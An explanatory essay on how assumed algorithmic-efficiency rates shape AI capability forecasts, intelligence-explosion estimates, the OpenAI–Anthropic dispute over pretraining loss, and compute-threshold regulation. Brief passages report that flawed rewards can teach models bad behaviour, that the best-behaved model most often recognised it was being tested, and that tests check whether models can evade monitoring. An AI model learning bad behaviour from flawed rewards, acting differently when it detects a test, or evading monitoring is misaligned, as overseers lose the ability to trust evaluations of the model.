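Forecasts of general-purpose AI have to cover business plans and medical advice as well as mathematics, but nobody has measured how fast efficiency improves on work without a clear score. Forecasters therefore use a rate measured on text prediction, benchmarks or image recognition. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and they assume that efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and 1,728-fold in three years. If they assume that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 40-fold a year and 64,000-fold in three years.

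After three years, growth of 40-fold a year produces 37 times as much effective compute as growth of 12-fold a year. Most measures of capability follow the logarithm of effective compute, though, and on that scale the gap is much smaller, 4.8 orders of magnitude against 3.2. The faster rate shortens the wait for any given level by about a third, so the forecast dates are further apart for levels that need more compute. An ability that needs a million times today's effective compute would arrive in 5.6 years at 12-fold a year and in 3.7 years at 40-fold. One that needs a trillion times today's effective compute would arrive in 11.1 or 7.5 years.

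### From effective compute to a score

To predict what a system will be able to do, a forecaster needs a curve that relates effective compute to a measure of ability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, a model's capability score rises by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. A 1,728-fold increase in compute therefore adds 1.25 to the score, and a 64,000-fold increase adds 1.86. The score rose by 1.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the forecast gains are 1.2 and 1.8 times as large.

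The two forecasts are further apart when expressed as time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that the horizon on software tasks grows roughly as compute to the power 0.454. With that exponent, if models can now complete two-hour tasks, in three years they would complete 59-hour tasks at the slower rate and 300-hour tasks at the faster one.

The exponent and the efficiency rate in that calculation come from the same history, so a different efficiency estimate implies a different exponent. The horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year while training compute grew about 4-fold. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year over that period, rather than the estimated 3.5-fold, then effective compute grew 40-fold a year and the exponent must have been only 0.32. Either efficiency rate, paired with its matching exponent, gives the same forecast of a 36-fold longer horizon after three years, as long as compute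 and efficiency keep growing at their old rates.

The efficiency rate starts to matter when one of the inputs changes. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold a year under the first pair and 2.1-fold under the second. A forecaster who takes the exponent from one study and a faster efficiency rate from another counts some of the progress twice.

The choice of years to fit can matter more than either number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR figures showing that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. Over three years, the slower rate would lengthen the horizon 48-fold and the faster rate 330-fold. Epoch AI finds a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared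 in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A straight line fitted to the earlier models would have predicted the best score of November 2025 almost two years too late.

These breaks are hard to interpret. Efficiency may have improved faster, or each unit of effective compute may have started to add more points. Both measures also depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers were targeting at the time. A point on the index also may not represent the same amount of ability at 150 as at 120.

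### Abilities that nobody had before

All of these conversions use catch-up rates, which leave out the savings that first made an ability possible. Hernandez and Brown argue that these savings exceed the measured ones, and their argument is clearest over a long period. For many problems, the only known method was once brute force, or trying every possibility. Better algorithms saved an enormous amount of compute because the compute they need grows much more slowly as the problem gets bigger. Hernandez and Brown infer that efficiency at a task may often improve faster before any system can do it than afterwards. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100-fold or more. A 100-fold gain would raise their estimate of the increase in effective compute from 7.5-million-fold to 750-million-fold.

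The argument is good evidence that the ImageNet figure is too low as a measure of all progress since 2012. It is much less useful for choosing next year's rate, because Hernandez and Brown concede that comparisons with much older methods sometimes produce huge numbers that mean little. A catch-up rate measured on recent language models may instead be too fast for the frontier, because distillation reduces the compute needed for old abilities without helping the most advanced developer go further.

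### The rates that forecasters chose

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological processes, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. She then projected when cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms would make that training affordable. Her median date was around 2050.

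Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, which is slower than the 16 months measured on ImageNet. She lowered the rate partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress elsewhere. Over a decade, efficiency improves 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years, and 59,000-fold if it triples every year. In its guide to the subject, Epoch AI cites Scott Alexander's argument that the slow rate may have made her median more than a decade too late, and says that her later estimate is probably in the 2030s.

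Cotra's reason for caution was sound, and Grace had given a similar warning in 2013. But nobody had data on how large the correction should be, and a seemingly small change in doubling time compounds to a factor of thousands over Cotra's forecast.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher investment and 3-fold from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Tenfold yearly growth compounds to 10-billion-fold over a decade, enough to run 10 billion copies of a system for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

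Genewein and colleagues cite the ImageNet studies to support the rate of 3-fold a year, but the doubling times in those studies, 16 months and nine months, equal only 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year. The estimates for language models fit the 3-fold rate better. They also cite the newer figure of 6-fold a year. Using 6 in place of 3 would multiply the ten-year total by about 1,000.

Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least 4-fold a year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This part of the forecast doesn't require converting efficiency into capability, because it concerns work that current systems can already do. For new abilities, they consider anything from linear to exponential growth possible. Capability would grow linearly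 if each further step took exponentially more effective compute, and exponentially if capability were proportional to effective compute.

Time-horizon forecasts explicitly convert algorithmic efficiency into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons (measured in logarithms), and compute for the rest. If compute were held constant, growth of 3.3-fold a year would slow to about 1.7-fold. That figure is also an input to forecasts of what happens when AI systems do the research themselves.

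### Returns to software research

So far, forecasters have extended the efficiency rate into the future. But if AI systems do AI research, efficiency gains can change that rate, because more efficient systems do more research on the same chips.

Whether this produces an acceleration depends on the returns to software research, the *r* that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess and other fields. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. After one doubling of total research, they work 2^*r* times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

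With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but progress would speed up dramatically before then. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. At the threshold of 1, every doubling takes the same time. People call the self-sustaining acceleration that occurs when *r* is above 1 a software intelligence explosion.

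Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects these published values:

| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
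| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The debate about general AI uses this measurement from chess directly, as one of very few available estimates. It is also the only estimate with a central value below the threshold. Christiano hoped to find out whether returns to research carry over between fields. If they do, chess is a reason to doubt that AI research would accelerate by itself. But the ranges overlap too much for the table to show whether chess really differs from the rest.

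The assumed efficiency rate matters here even when it doesn't change the forecast for ordinary progress. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency rate by 0.86 gives an *r* of 1.3 for 3-fold a year (1.10 / 0.86) and 2.7 for 10-fold (2.30 / 0.86). In Epoch AI's guide, Anson Ho notes that moving from the old 3-fold baseline to his own guess of 10-fold makes an explosion look much more likely.

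Ho also gives a reason to lower the estimates: gains that came from growing budgets shouldn't be credited to researchers. If new methods account for only a 1.6-fold gain a year, as the slopes from the Gundlach experiments suggest, *r* falls from 1.3 to about 0.5.

AI researchers might get around this by finding methods that work much better at a given budget, or by building better training tasks and data. Ho suspects such gains are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more of them already. He leans against a dramatic explosion but gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

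### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Most calculations of *r* treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Efficiency here refers to the compute used to run finished models, not to train them.

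A self-sustaining acceleration needs both. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Then even unlimited compute can raise research output only so far before the human tasks hold everything up. The limit is

*L*(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *L* is the human workforce, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With *α* at 0.9 and Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, the limit is about 370 times what the people could do alone. If tasks couldn't make up for each other at all (*σ* of 0), it would be 10 times.

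Greater capability without greater efficiency also can't keep the total amount of research growing, but for a different reason. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Each condition has its own return, and both returns have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) by the staff growth rate of 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07.

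The capability estimate takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from algorithms, which gives a return of 3.45.

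Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7% the reverse happened. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and the model too simple to provide one.

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

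His rate of 0.92 pools four estimates that measure different things. Used alone, inference prices, pretraining loss and ImageNet would each give a return on efficiency between 1.07 and 1.36. The fourth estimate, the 9% a year that remains after removing all scale-dependent gains from the experiments on Transformers, would give 0.1. So the answer depends largely on how much weight the scale-dependence argument should get, which simulation can't determine.

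The capability figure may be less reliable than it looks. If research tasks resemble the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where longer projects weren't harder for AI, a longer time horizon doesn't reliably mean a larger automated share. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could slow even a very large automated workforce. In the other direction, his model includes AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain, while other forecasters expect such AI to be a main cause of acceleration.

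### Forecasts from the speed of research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its model used time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Small changes in the assumed trend had large effects. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it shortened the assumed doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to about 4.

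By August the group had come to see the method as weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. The group now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. For example, when uplift rises from 1.5 to 5, the extrapolated value doubles three times, from 0.5 to 4.

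The November forecast depends even less on measured efficiency. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

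A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress can require a much larger increase in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If progress means growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and the old pace was 12-fold a year, the new pace is 12^1.7, or about 68-fold. If training compute still grows 4-fold a year, efficiency has to grow 17-fold, up from 3-fold. Nobody outside the company has measured such a rate, so the forecast implies very fast efficiency gains but doesn't use them as evidence.

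From there the group used several methods to date a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones in the world:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
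| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift from each added point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

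Several of the methods depend on reports from one company about one year, so they agree more than independent methods would. The full model also gives a later date when its runs must match a second estimate, a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline. According to the same post, Paul Christiano, for years the main defender of gradual progress, now also predicts very rapid progress soon.

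### How the forecasts have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the numerical predictions in their scenario *AI 2027*. They found that by the end of 2025 the predicted quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first count, giving each prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

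Lifland and colleagues had expected progress to be too fast, but by August 2026 they expected it to be too slow. They report that even the most aggressive version of their August model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the other quantities had been behind it.

Cotra's median was probably too late, largely because of her efficiency rate. The AI Futures Project's misses are harder to explain. The group considered both wrong parameters and a wrong model structure as causes of the August error but reached no strong conclusion. A few correlated forecasts are too little evidence for choosing an efficiency rate, though they show that a group can revise its methods every few months and still be surprised by new data.

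### Pretraining loss or finished ability

An efficiency rate depends on which measure of performance stays fixed. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which measure to use. Their dispute was about safety limits, but the choice matters just as much for forecasts.

In his November post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, as if the model were choosing between roughly two equally likely options for each token. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models.

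Pachocki argues that perplexity stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Tests that challenged GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly useless by GPT-4, while loss kept falling and new abilities kept appearing. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.

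He concedes several weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low loss can go. This uncertainty directly affects efficiency estimates. Suppose loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The loss that training can remove would fall by 5% if the floor were zero, but by 20% if the floor were 0.60. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the 5% reduction would take 1.7 times the effective compute and the 20% reduction would take 11 times. The same two loss measurements can therefore imply very different efficiency gains.

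Companies also measure loss on different text, so the 0.237 Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 can't be compared with the 0.761 OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, considers loss a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's models show as clearly as OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A forecaster who holds loss fixed instead of the index would miss this 10.5-point gain, which equals more than a year and a half of progress at the rate for models without reasoning.

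OpenAI's own figures show the same thing over a longer period. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. The reverse happened in 2026, when METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had begun falling 4 to 10 times faster but the ECI didn't rise correspondingly faster, as 凤凰网 reports. A formula for converting loss to ability that was fitted to one of these periods would have failed in the other.

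Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers give up almost nothing by raising it. To get a worse score on a test of finished models, they would usually have to make the product worse or lie about the result. This objection matters much less to a forecaster as long as no rule depends on the loss.

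He also expects a cap on pretraining to make developers do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where flawed rewards can teach bad behaviour. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's tests. The evidence is preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

Kaplan's argument is more convincing for forecasts of what finished systems can do, since post-training has produced too much of the recent gain to leave out. Loss still works well for tracking pretraining alone, and it gives an early reading before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan proposes using loss alongside measures of finished models, including the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research.

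### Rules based on training compute

Governments have mostly relied on training compute rather than either measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to define a frontier model, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Compute is easy to define and developers know it before training starts, but models trained below a fixed threshold become more capable each year as efficiency improves.

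Most of the 2026 Claude models already fall below the American threshold. Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress. If it falls 10-fold a year, the cut makes up for one year, and if it falls 60-fold, the cut makes up for less than seven months.

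Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A rule that counted all the compute a developer has would therefore stay useful longer than one that counts only the largest run, although it would be less informative about any particular model.

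Bans on large training runs face a harder problem than disclosure laws do. *The Closing Window* considers an international agreement that forbids runs above a threshold and monitors every large cluster of AI chips. Lowering the threshold would work only temporarily, because eventually a dangerous model would need so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster too small to monitor.

In the extreme case, efficiency gains would let a single consumer graphics card do the training. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A training requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to that level in about nine years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, four and a half years at 10-fold, or two and a half at 60-fold. These times are probably too short, because some of the methods behind the measured rates save much less compute in small training runs.

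*The Closing Window* proposes restricting both AI training and research into making it more efficient. Relatively few people can advance the frontier of this research, which would make their work easier to track. But a model that can do AI research would make the research restrictions far less effective. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few.
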